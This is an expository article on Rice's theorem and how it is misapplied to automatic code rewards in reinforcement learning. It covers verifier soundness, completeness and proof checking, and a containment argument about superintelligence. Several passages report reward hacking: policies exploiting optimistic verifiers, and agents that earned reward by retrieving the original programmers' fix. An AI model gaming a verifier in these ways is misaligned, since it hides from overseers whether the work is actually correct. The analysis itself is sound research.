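# Misreadings of Rice's theorem in arguments about unhackable code rewards

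## What does Rice's theorem say, and what is a code reward?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, which studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Roughly, it rules out any algorithm that can always tell whether an arbitrary program does a particular job, such as sorting lists. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. A code reward is a number that a computer calculates automatically from a program an AI model wrote. Developers use it to train the model to write better programs.

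A code reward is therefore an algorithm that judges programs, and the theorem limits such algorithms. People disagree about how much this matters. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites the theorem to support the view that a perfect code checker is not a realistic target. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which holds that automatic checks nearly eliminate cheating because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

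### Programs and their properties

In Rice's theorem, a program is a finite text in a programming language that a machine can execute step by step. A Python script that sorts a list is a program, but an infinite table that pairs every possible list with its sorted version is not, because no finite text contains it. The language must also be Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation that a computer can carry out. Python, C and Java are Turing-complete, and Kalhauge's *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on program analysis, also includes PowerPoint.

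A deterministic program computes a partial function, which gives each input at most one output. The function is called "partial" because the program may run forever on some inputs, and the function has no value there. For example, a program that halves even numbers and loops forever on odd ones computes a partial function defined only on even numbers. A program that returns a fresh random number on each run does not compute a partial function, because the same input can lead to different outputs.

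Very different programs can compute the same function. *Universality and uncomputability*, a chapter of Boaz Barak's textbook on theoretical computer science, gives two short C programs that double a number k. One returns 2 × k directly, while the other starts at zero and adds 2 in a loop, k times. They return the same result for every non-negative integer. A property of programs is semantic if, whenever two programs compute the same partial function, either both have the property or neither does.

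"Sorts every list" is a semantic property, but "contains a loop" is not, because one of the doubling programs contains a loop and the other does not. "Passes these 12 tests within 10 seconds" is not semantic either, since a fast sorting program and a very slow one compute the same function but only the fast one passes. Without the time limit, the property is semantic, because "returns the right output on these 12 inputs" depends only on the function. We can decide the timed version by running the tests and stopping at the time limit. The untimed version falls under Rice's theorem and is undecidable, because a program that has not answered yet might still answer later.

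A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one program lacks it. "Sorts every list" is non-trivial because merge sort has it and a program that loops forever lacks it. "Gives every input at most one output" is trivial because every program that computes a partial function has it.

A property is decidable if a single algorithm can take any program, always halt, and always return the right answer. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which contains a computer-checked version of the proof, gives the same definition, with the algorithm returning 1 if the program has the property and 0 if it does not. Whether a program contains the word *while* is decidable, since a text search settles it, but whether a program halts when given the input 0 is undecidable.

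A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. Barak's chapter gives the example "halts on the input 0 and has no variable named Yale". Renaming a variable can change whether a program has this property, so the property is not semantic. But an algorithm that decided it would also let us decide whether a program halts on the input 0, because we could first rename any variable named Yale.

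### The theorem and its proof

With these terms in place, the exact statement is short:

> Let P be a property of programs in a Turing-complete language. If P is semantic and non-trivial, then P is undecidable.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, originally proved the theorem for sets of whole numbers that some program can list. He showed that no general method can decide from the listing program whether the set has a given non-trivial property. Textbooks usually restate the result for functions, as above. Rice also put it more dramatically, saying that no general method can extract any information at all about the set from the program. The next sentence of the paper qualifies this: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

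The proof works by reduction. It shows that an algorithm for deciding P would also yield an algorithm for the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program p eventually stops on a given input x. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm decides P. Take "sorts every list" as the property, and suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker for it, `sorts_every_list`. Then the following procedure would solve the halting problem:

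```
halts(p, x):
    write the text of this new program t:
        t(list):
            run p on x, and ignore the result
            return merge_sort(list)
    return sorts_every_list(t)
```

If p stops on x, then t finishes running p, moves on to its second line, and sorts whatever list it received. So t sorts every list, and the checker returns yes. If p runs forever on x, then t never reaches its second line and returns nothing for any list, so the checker returns no. Either way, the checker's answer about t is also the correct answer to whether p stops on x. `halts` writes out the text of t without running it and passes the text to the checker, which by assumption always finishes.

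The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property. If the loop-forever program lacks the property, we replace merge sort with a program that has it. If the loop-forever program has the property, we use a program that lacks it and reverse the final answer. Such a program exists because the property is non-trivial, and t gets the same verdict as the program whose behaviour it copies because the property is semantic.

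It remains to show that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose `halts` did exist. Then a programmer could write this:

```
fool(q):
    if halts(q, q): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When `fool` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so no correct `halts` can exist. Strachey (1965) published a few-line version of this proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, explaining that Alan Turing had once told him the argument in a railway carriage and that he had promptly forgotten the details. Most textbooks credit the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, argues that Turing treated related questions about what a machine prints. By Lucas's account, Stephen Kleene essentially formulated the problem in 1952, and Martin Davis stated it under its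 present name in 1958.

One might hope that all the trouble comes from programs that run forever, and that it would vanish if every candidate came with a promise to halt. Rice considered this too, and proved that the result survives for properties of the set that a program lists, even if the method only has to be right about programs that always halt. Sorting is no easier. Given p and x, write this program instead:

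```
u(list):
    run p on x for as many steps as the list has items
    if p has stopped by then: return an empty list
    otherwise: return merge_sort(list)
```

The program u halts on every list. It sorts every list correctly if p never stops on x, but if p stops after 1,000 steps, u fails on every list of 1,000 items or more. A checker for correct sorting would therefore solve the halting problem even if it were reliable only for programs that always halt. Knowing that a program always halts does make some simpler properties easy to check. For example, one can find out whether it returns 0 on the input 0 by running it on 0 and checking the output once it finishes.

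### For every checker, some program

The order of the quantifiers carries much of the theorem's meaning. For a semantic, non-trivial property:

> For every algorithm A, there is a program p such that A gives the wrong answer about p or never answers.

The program p depends on the algorithm A, and no single program defeats every algorithm. Any given p either has the property or lacks it, so either the algorithm that always returns yes or the one that always returns no is right about p. Overlooking this dependence makes the theorem sound much stronger than it is. *Rice's theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Bristol, opens with the slogan that telling what a program does from its source code is either trivial or impossible. That is true of a single method that has to handle all programs, but not of any particular program, and people often prove things about particular programs.

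The theorem also does not identify which programs a given algorithm will get wrong, but a separate construction can identify one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a paper about certifying that a modified AI agent improves on the original, builds a candidate that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it. For sorting, the candidate contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the candidate's own text, which a program can obtain by a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem. If the verdict is "sorts every list", the candidate returns its input unsorted. If the verdict is "does not", it sorts properly. The checker is therefore wrong about this candidate or never finishes, but nobody trying to sort a list would write such a program.

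The theorem also doesn't show how common the failures are. There must be infinitely many, because a programmer could list a finite number in a table with the right answers and get a perfect checker. But the failures can still be a tiny share of all programs, or of the programs people write.

Rice's theorem also leaves open which way a checker errs. A checker that rejects every program is wrong only about the correct programs, while one that accepts every program makes the opposite errors. For some properties, an algorithm can be right whenever it answers but fail to answer in some cases. To check whether a program returns 0 on the input 0, for example, an algorithm can run the program on that input and accept if it returns 0, though the run may never end. Computer scientists call such a property semidecidable, and *Computability and Uncomputability*, lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College,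 points out that Rice's theorem does not settle whether a property is semidecidable.

### How a code reward trains a model

Developers use code rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and a reward makes successful ones more likely in future. The model in training is called the policy. For any programming task, the policy defines a probability distribution over programs. The verifier is the algorithm that accepts or rejects a program, usually with a reward of 1 or 0. Many researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the name first appeared with the Tülu 3 training recipe and spread with the model DeepSeek-R1.

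*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a minimal code reward in about twenty lines of Python. The function saves the model's program to one file and a set of tests to another, then runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1.0 if the test run reports success, and 0.0 if it doesn't or if time runs out. (According to a comment in the code, this is a teaching skeleton, and real use requires a hardened sandbox.) Nothing about computing this reward is undecidable, since the function always finishes. But it only determines whether a particular test run reported success within three seconds, while the designer wanted to know whether the program is correct.

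Larger systems follow the same plan. To build tasks from real software, the Qwen Team takes changes that programmers made on GitHub and separates each one into the fix and its tests. It then restores the code to its state before the fix and asks the model to repair it. The reward is the pass or fail result of a test script. Before using the script, the team requires it to fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This confirms that the script can distinguish those two versions, but not that it will correctly judge other code the model writes.

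Training then repeats a simple loop. The policy writes several programs for the same task, the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that programs with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, the size of the push for program *i* is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

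In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose the policy writes 16 programs and the verifier accepts 4. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the verifier accepts all 16 or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

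That last case causes trouble on hard problems, so some developers reward the fraction of tests passed instead. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across three models and found no reliable gain from the fractional reward. In the main experiment, the share of test problems solved on the first attempt was 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.9% with the fractional one. With 16 attempts, the shares were 57.6% and 55.6%. A program that passes most of its tests is not reliably close to a correct one. All-or-nothing rewards are also simpler to reason about, because the verifier gives a yes-or-no answer, the type that Rice's theorem concerns.

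### Four outcomes of a check

Judging a verifier requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do on every allowed input. A program is correct if it meets the specification. The true reward, meaning what the designer wants, is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Comparing the verifier's verdict with the true reward gives four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table are for an imaginary policy that writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them correct.

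| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | True accept (360) | False reject (40) |
| Program is wrong | False accept (30) | True reject (570) |

A false accept rewards the policy for a wrong program and makes similar programs more likely, while a false reject pushes the policy away from a program that worked. Both happen in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a longer test suite rejects, although on inspection only about half of the programs in that group were wrong. They also cite an audit of tests that a language model wrote for software repairs, in which 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

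A verifier is sound if it never accepts an incorrect program, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. If correctness is a non-trivial semantic property, then by Rice's theorem no verifier that always halts can be both. A designer can still require soundness and accept that the verifier will reject some correct programs.

The harm from rejecting correct programs depends on coverage, the share of a policy's correct programs that the verifier accepts. In the table, coverage is 360 out of 400, or 90%. Completeness requires the verifier to accept every correct program that anyone could write. A verifier that is far from complete can still have 100% coverage if the policy never writes the correct programs it would reject. Coverage can also change during training, even if the verifier stays the same, because the policy changes.

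The share of rewarded programs that are wrong depends on the policy as well as on the verifier's false-accept rate. In the table, the verifier accepts 30 of 600 wrong programs, a rate of 5%, and about 8% of the programs it rewards are wrong. If a much weaker policy writes only 10 correct programs in 1,000, the same verifier accepts 9 correct programs and roughly 50 wrong ones, so about 85% of the rewarded programs are wrong. Training can still work, because a correct program has a 90% chance of reward and a wrong one 5%, so on average the policy moves in the right direction. According to Gupta and Joshi's general formula, random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, which here is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. The formula fails when the errors are not random and the policy can learn what triggers them.

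These terms are used in conflicting ways in the literature. In papers on training, a "positive" is usually an accepted program, so a false positive is a false accept. For people who build bug-finding tools, a positive is a reported bug, so a false positive is a false alarm about good code (a false reject) and a false negative is a missed bug (a false accept). The use of "sound" is even more confusing. Kalhauge notes that a sound analysis that rejects buggy programs is the same thing as a complete analysis that finds bugs, so the same tool can be called sound or complete depending on how its task is described. Some authors call a bug-finder sound if every bug it reports is real, though such a tool may accept any number of wrong programs. Others call it sound if it misses no bugs, which matches the definition of a sound verifier above.

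## How is the theorem used against code rewards, and where does the argument fail?

People who cite Rice's theorem against code rewards usually do so in a sentence or a footnote. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Correctness is a non-trivial semantic property of programs.
2. So no algorithm decides it.
3. So every code reward gives the wrong verdict on some program.
4. So every code reward pays for some wrong program.
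5. So training will find such programs, and the policy will learn to write them.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for arbitrary programs if the specification concerns only a program's outputs and at least one program meets it. Step 3 follows from step 2 because a code reward always returns a number, so it can fail only by returning a wrong answer.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the wrong verdict in step 3 may be a false reject. For example, a verifier could accept a program only if its text exactly matches one merge sort that somebody has proved correct. This verifier would reject every other correct sorting program, so it would make infinitely many errors, but it would never reward a program that fails to sort. Step 3 shows only that a code reward accepts some incorrect program or rejects some correct one.

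Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, keeps the two errors apart when asking whether anyone can certify that an AI system behaves as intended. Agarwal treats soundness, completeness and a practical running time as separate goals, and concludes that no procedure reaches all three. (Agarwal adds that any two of the goals are compatible. That is true of the bounded neural networks in the paper's examples, but for Turing-complete systems no procedure that always halts is both sound and complete, however long it runs.)

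Whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects matters a great deal in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which a program could compute the true reward exactly, and compared training on that reward with training on deliberately damaged versions. One verifier that erred towards accepting reduced the policy's true reward in every replication run, and policies exploited a second one, built differently, even more. False rejects can also be harmful. According to *The Verification Horizon*, an evaluator that filters training data mainly needs few false accepts and can discard good samples, but one that gives everything a low score brings reinforcement learning to a halt.

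Step 5 would need separate evidence even if step 4 were true. A policy earns reward only for programs it writes. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts only one in a trillion of the programs the policy writes. If training samples 100 million programs, the chance of at least one false accept is about 1 in 10,000. This estimate assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy, and rewards for similar programs could make false accepts more likely over time. Whether they do depends on the policy and on which wrong programs the verifier accepts.

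*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect verifier raises the verifier's reward while correctness falls. The same effect appeared in an experiment with a language model, and a correction based on auditing some of the model's responses reversed the trend. Step 5 therefore describes a real effect, but one that occurs only under certain conditions. Those conditions can't be derived from Rice's theorem, which doesn't deal with policies or probabilities.

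### The footnote in *The Verification Horizon*

The most prominent use of the theorem against code rewards is a footnote in the Qwen Team's paper of June 2026. The text before the footnote makes a different argument. Tests, scoring rubrics and AI judges are only stand-ins for what the user wants, and users often can't fully say what they want until they see something go wrong. Training then widens the gap between the stand-in and the real aim, because the model learns to exploit the places where they differ. The Qwen Team concludes that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. In the next sentence, it describes verification as a horizon that keeps receding as the model grows stronger. The footnote at the end of that sentence states Rice's theorem and adds that this "independently supports the claim from the perspective of computability theory".

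"The claim" could refer to either sentence. The more natural reading is that a perfect verifier is unrealistic, and if so, the footnote is right. But that claim is modest, because a verifier is imperfect even if its only mistake is to reject some good programs.

If "the claim" is the receding horizon, the theorem does not support it. The theorem also does not support the thesis in the paper's abstract that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". A fixed verifier misjudges a fixed set of programs, and a stronger policy does not enlarge that set. The stronger policy may write programs from the set more often, or less often if it has become better at the task. If the verifier is sound, the set contains no wrong programs, so even the strongest possible policy cannot find a false accept.

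As a remedy, the Qwen Team recommends a verifier that developers keep rebuilding as the policy improves. But each rebuilt version is still an algorithm, so it also misjudges infinitely many programs. If Rice's theorem were a reason to give up on fixed rewards, it would be an equally good reason to give up on updated ones. Any advantage of updating must come from something else, such as patching errors that the current policy has started to exploit.

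The thesis really rests on the argument about stand-ins, on formal work on reward hacking by Skalse and co-authors, and on the team's own training runs. It may well be true of the rewards the team studied. But several of the problems that *The Verification Horizon* describes would remain even with an infallible judge of correctness. Some tasks refer to private Slack discussions that the model cannot read, and some tests pass only if the output contains a typing error. A perfect judge would still enforce the wrong requirement. Other agents earned their reward by retrieving the original programmers' fix. That fix may be correct, and if so, a perfect judge of programs would reward it too. The developers object to how the agent obtained the fix, which is not a property of the program.

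### A chore scheduler that passes its tests

Basak (2026), in *This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents*, illustrates the theorem with a short Rust program that assigns chores to three roommates, Alice, Bob and Cara. Under its rules, nobody does the same chore twice in a row, people with fewer assignments so far get priority, anyone who has just had a turn gets a cooldown, and some people are unavailable on certain days. The program passes all 12 of its tests. When Basak simulates nine weeks, Alice gets 28 assignments, Bob gets 26 and Cara gets 9, where an equal split would give each of them 21.

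In the essay, this result leads into Rice's theorem. "Is this scheduler fair?" is a question about a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can answer it reliably for arbitrary source code. That is correct if fairness has a precise definition, but it does not explain why the tests missed the problem. Basak found the unfairness by running the program for 63 simulated days and counting, which is a finite computation. It is even an automatic one, because the simulation prints a warning that the gap of 19 between Alice and Cara is too large. A thirteenth test could make the same comparison:

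```
simulate 63 days, with Cara away from Monday to Wednesday
fail if anyone has over 10 more assignments than anyone else
```

The scheduler fails this test, and a code reward that included it would have paid nothing.

The 12 tests omitted the requirement for a roughly even split of work over several weeks when one person is often away. Basak lists workload balancing among the things they cover, but a test of that requirement would have failed, and all 12 pass. The rules do not include the requirement either. The code ranks people by cooldown first and uses their total assignments only to break ties. Basak attributes the imbalance to Cara's absences, which left her behind, and to a priority rule too weak to let her catch up.

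Someone has to decide what fairness means before writing the missing requirement. Rice's theorem has no bearing on that decision and applies only after it is made. If fairness means equal numbers of chores, Cara should do 21. If it means chores in proportion to the days each person is available, she should do 14, since she is free on 36 of the 63 days and the other two are free on all of them. Nine is too few by either definition, but a scheduler that gave her 14 would be fair only by the second.

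A stronger requirement would be fairness for every possible roster over any number of weeks. No finite number of simulations could confirm that, but a single bad roster would refute it, and Basak's simulation produced one.

### Judging any program and writing one

*This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents* goes well beyond schedulers in its conclusion, where Basak calls a perfect coding agent an oxymoron and predicts that even a superintelligent AI will not write perfect code. The essay has moved from judging programs to writing them. The judge in Rice's theorem has to give the right verdict on every possible program, while a programmer needs only one program that works and can choose one whose correctness is easy to establish. An agent that answers every request for a sorting program with the same merge sort is perfect at that task, even though no algorithm can recognise every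 sorting program.

*Design, Implement and Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the inference would also seem to rule out writing any useful software. Programmers develop a program along with an understanding of why it works, rather than picking an arbitrary program and then checking whether it works.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same distinction for AI systems. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model always produces acceptable outputs. They then show how to build models that do. In one construction, a judging function inspects each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a default that is known to be acceptable. The same trick works for sorting:

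```
safe_sort(list):
    run an unknown routine on a copy of the list, for at most 10 seconds
    if it returned an ordered list with the same items: return that list
    otherwise: return merge_sort(list)
```

As long as the unknown routine runs in isolation, we can be sure that `safe_sort` sorts every list, whatever the routine does and even if no existing tool could analyse it. The method depends on being able to check a single output, which is easy for sorting. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judging function is the main difficulty for AI systems, and that falling back on a default can make a system less useful.

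Program writers do face a limit, because no agent can write a correct program for every precise specification that some program meets. If one could, we could give it this specification: "Whatever the input, return 1 if program p stops on x, and return 0 if it does not." Either the program that always returns 1 or the program that always returns 0 meets it, so the agent would have to give us a correct program, and running that program would tell us whether p stops on x. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Basak is therefore right if "perfect" means correct on every specification that anyone could state. But the argument does not rule out an agent that declines some requests and is right whenever it delivers a program, and it does not show that such an agent would have to decline anything people actually want.

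The distinction matters for code rewards because the policy writes the programs that the verifier judges. Rewarding the policy only for programs the verifier can approve creates an incentive to write programs that are easy to check. The policy can also supply evidence with the program, which changes the verifier's task.

### Tests, proofs and decidability

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues propose that benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models, require a model to submit a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. A computer would check the proof.

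Amrollahi and colleagues write that proofs escape two mathematical limits on tests. The first is that a test suite checks finitely many inputs, so it cannot establish a claim about infinitely many. The second is that a test suite is "bounded by decidability", because running tests is a computation and, by Rice's theorem, no computation decides correctness.

The argument is right that a test suite can check only finitely many inputs. Its example is a function that checks whether a number is prime. However many numbers the suite includes, the function could still fail on a larger one, whereas a proof can cover every number.

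The appeal to undecidability does not separate tests from proofs, because a proof checker is an algorithm too. It reads a program, a specification and a proof, checks each step, and returns yes or no in finite time. The paper says that "tests, being computable, cannot decide what no algorithm decides", and the sentence is just as true of proof checkers. Neither method is both sound and complete, and they fall short in different ways:

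| | Can it accept a wrong program? | Can it reject a correct program? |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite with a time limit | Yes, if the program fails only on untested inputs | Yes, if the program is too slow or an expected output is wrong |
| Proof checker | No, if the checker works and the specification is right | Yes, if nobody supplies a valid proof |

So a proof checker gains soundness, but the undecidability remains in the search for a proof. A computer could list every possible proof in order and check each one. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Requiring a proof moves this difficulty from the verifier to whatever writes the program, which in training is the policy.

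The paper's example about termination also confuses the two limits. Amrollahi and colleagues argue from the halting problem that no test suite can verify that a program stops on every input. For example, a loop might start at n and subtract 1 until it reaches 0. Tests cannot show that it stops for every n, because there are infinitely many values of n. Termination can still be proved in one line, since the number gets smaller each time and cannot go below 0, so undecidability is not the obstacle. Lean, the proof language the paper uses, accepts such termination arguments.

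In the same passage, Amrollahi and colleagues correctly say that proof-based evaluation is not complete, since a correct program may lack a proof in the chosen logic or within the available search time, as often happened in their experiments. They describe its advantage as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". This description is accurate and does not depend on the claim that proofs escape undecidability.

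Other papers on training make the opposite mistake and ignore the theorem. The conclusion of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) begins by stating that program verifiers "decide correctness". These verifiers accept a program when they can complete a proof, usually with the help of annotations that the programmer has added, so they may reject a correct program because its annotations are insufficient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* likewise opens by calling the verifier in mathematics and code "exact", which is even less accurate when the verifier is a test suite. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) is more careful. It trains models on formally verified Rust programs and describes the reward as "sound", which is compatible with Rice's theorem even though Rust is Turing-complete. It also calls the reward "non-exploitable", but soundness alone does not guarantee that.

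### One question and a family of questions

*The Verification Horizon* states in a footnote that every non-trivial semantic property "of a program" is undecidable. Undecidability applies to the whole family of questions, one for each program. For a single program, the only difficulty is finding the answer. The phrase "of a program" can mislead readers into thinking that a particular program's correctness could be undecidable.

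Sometimes that difficulty is severe. The program u, described earlier, runs p on x for as many steps as the list has items and sorts the list correctly unless p has stopped. Suppose p searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, p never stops and u sorts every list. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that u is correct either. A verifier that required a proof from these axioms would have to reject u. That would be a false reject, but the designer would lose only a sorting program that nobody wanted.

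The best-known case of confusing one program with all programs is an argument about controlling AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) argues that no algorithm can reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than people. Its proof uses the same reduction from the halting problem as the one for sorting, with a routine that harms humans in place of merge sort. It also assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program.

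Step 4 of the argument about code rewards has a close counterpart here. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The second half of this definition rules out false alarms, so a strategy that blocked every action would prevent all the harm in their model but would not count as containment. They object to total isolation because it would throw away the benefits of the AI. Losing those benefits is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible.

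The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that engineers study particular programs and routinely predict what they will do. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since developers could design one that doesn't. It grants that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

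This answer only partly applies to code rewards. The engineers in CSER's reply choose which program to study, whereas a code reward has to judge whatever the policy writes, possibly millions of programs that nobody has looked at. But the verifier does not have to judge them all correctly, because it can withhold the reward whenever it cannot establish that a program is correct. A reply in the discussion of *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a LessWrong question about whether one AI could learn anything reliable from another's source code, gives a working example. Languages such as Coq have type checkers that accept only programs that halt. Because the checkers cannot solve the halting problem, they also reject some programs that would have halted, and programmers rewrite those until the checker accepts them.

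## What does the theorem rule out for a code reward, and what does it leave possible?

A verifier that always halts cannot be both sound and complete, but it can easily be sound. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, define a verifier as an algorithm that always halts and answers either "true" or "don't know". They note that a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound, because it never makes a claim that could be wrong. It is useless as a code reward because it rejects every program, and a policy learns nothing if every program earns zero.

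A verifier that accepts only programs on a list is slightly more useful, provided somebody has proved every program on the list correct. The merge sort matcher described earlier is a list with one entry. A longer list covers more correct programs, but this helps only if the policy happens to write them. Making the list also requires somebody to have solved the task already, so there is little need for a policy to solve it again.

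A third verifier accepts a program, even one nobody has seen before, only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them correct, and supplies valid proofs for 240 of those. The verifier then rewards 240 programs, all of them correct, and its coverage is 60% of the correct programs. The policy can raise coverage by learning to write valid proofs for more of its correct programs, since a correct program gets no reward without one.

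In all three cases, a reward of 0 means "don't know" rather than "wrong", although training treats the two alike.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and the last one says that the program meets its specification. A proof checker only has to compare each statement with the axioms and rules, so it always finishes, even when the proof is about infinitely many inputs. Take the program that doubles a number by repeated addition:

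```
double(k):
    total = 0
    repeat k times: total = total + 2
    return total
```

A proof that it works for every k can rest on one claim, that after i rounds the total is 2i. Such a claim is called a loop invariant, and a checker needs to confirm three things:

- Before the first round, the total is 0, which is 2 × 0.
- If the total is 2i after i rounds, then one more round makes it 2i + 2, which is 2(i + 1).
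- After k rounds the program returns the total, which is 2k.

The checker never runs the program. The facts it checks involve only addition and equality of whole numbers, and an algorithm can decide all such statements. If the statements also involve multiplying variables, no algorithm can decide all of them, so the policy may have to supply a proof of each step along with the invariant.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one because there are infinitely many texts to consider. In *Long and short proofs*, Calude and Staiger (2022) contrast the two problems. An algorithm can tell whether a text is a valid proof, but no algorithm can tell whether any given statement has a proof if the axioms are consistent and include enough arithmetic.

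The search through all possible proofs described earlier finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise runs forever. It is also too slow to use, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^340 texts of 200 symbols.

The policy can do better than blind search because it chose the program and may be able to explain why it works. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a classification of methods for checking AI reasoning, similarly argues that no verifier can be complete for arbitrary properties, partly because of Rice's theorem, but that checking a given proof is decidable.

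### A correct program that earns nothing

For any sound verifier V that always halts, there is a recipe for a correct program that V rejects. With sorting as the task, the program is:

```
d(list):
    run V on the text of d
    if V accepts: return an empty list
    otherwise: return merge_sort(list)
```

The argument has four steps:

1. V always halts, so d always gets past its first line.
2. Suppose V accepts d. Then d returns an empty list whatever its input, which is wrong for any list with something in it. V would have accepted a wrong program, which a sound verifier never does.
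3. So V rejects d.
4. So d always reaches its last line and sorts the list. V has rejected a correct program.

Kleene's recursion theorem allows d to refer to its own text. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states that for any computable procedure f(x, y) there is a program n that returns f(n, y) on every input y. Here f(x, y) runs V on x and, depending on the verdict, returns either an empty list or y sorted. The resulting program n is d.

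The trick behind the theorem also works in English: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program can produce its own code in the same way, by storing a template of that code and inserting a quoted copy of the template into the template itself.

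An adversary who knows V's code can therefore always write a correct program that V does not reward. A sound V accepts no wrong programs, so the adversary cannot use the theorem to get a reward for one. Training would also give a policy no incentive to write d, because d gets no reward.

If V is not sound, the recipe still produces an error, but it may be a false accept or a false reject. Suppose V is the short test-based reward described earlier, which runs a program's tests with a three-second limit, and the sandbox lets d start test runs of its own. When V tests d, d starts V on d, which starts another copy of d, and so on. Each copy waits for a test run that started slightly later than its own, so the outermost run reaches the three-second limit first, and V rejects d. When somebody runs d outside the tests, it waits about three seconds, receives the rejection and sorts the list. So d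 is correct, if the specification has no speed requirement, and V has made a false reject. V also accepts some wrong programs, but that is because its tests omit some inputs.

Certificates do not remove the false rejects. If V takes a program together with a certificate, the adversary writes this program instead:

```
g(list):
    for every text c with no more characters than the list has items:
        if V accepts g with c as its certificate: return an empty list
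    return merge_sort(list)
```

Suppose V accepts g with a 500-character certificate. Then g returns an empty list whenever its input has 500 items or more, so V has accepted a wrong program. A sound V therefore accepts no certificate for g, so g sorts every list, but nobody can earn the reward for it. *Versions of Gödel's incompleteness Theorem* (Maimon and Matos, 2014) presents Gödel's theorem in much the same way, as a program that searches for a proof about itself and misbehaves if it finds one.

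The argument in the last paragraph proves that g is correct, assuming that V is sound. If V is a proof checker of the usual kind, its own axioms cannot prove its soundness, by Gödel's second theorem. Anyone who trusts V can add its soundness as a new axiom and get a stronger verifier that accepts g. But a new version of g, built from the stronger verifier's code, is rejected by that verifier.

### Three things no code reward can have

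The program d rules out any code reward that equals the true reward on every program. This holds whether the reward uses tests, proofs or an AI judge, since an algorithm computes it in each case.

It also rules out a final verifier, meaning a sound one that nobody could improve without making it unsound. Cousot and colleagues prove this with a simple patch. Suppose a sound verifier V rejects a correct program Q. Then define a new verifier:

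```
V2(program):
    if the program's text is exactly the text of Q: accept
    otherwise: return V's verdict
```

Suppose a sound verifier V rejects a correct program Q, and let V2 accept Q and every program V accepts. V2 is also sound, because Q is correct, and it accepts one more correct program than V. Every sound verifier can be improved this way, because Rice's theorem rules out a sound verifier that accepts every correct program when correctness is a non-trivial semantic property.

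The patch shows that a better verifier exists, but somebody has to know that Q is correct before installing the patch. The designer knows that d is correct because V is sound, and so could add d to the accepted programs, build a new d from the patched verifier, add that, and continue. Automating the process does not help, because a verifier that accepts the entire sequence is still an algorithm and the same recipe works on it.

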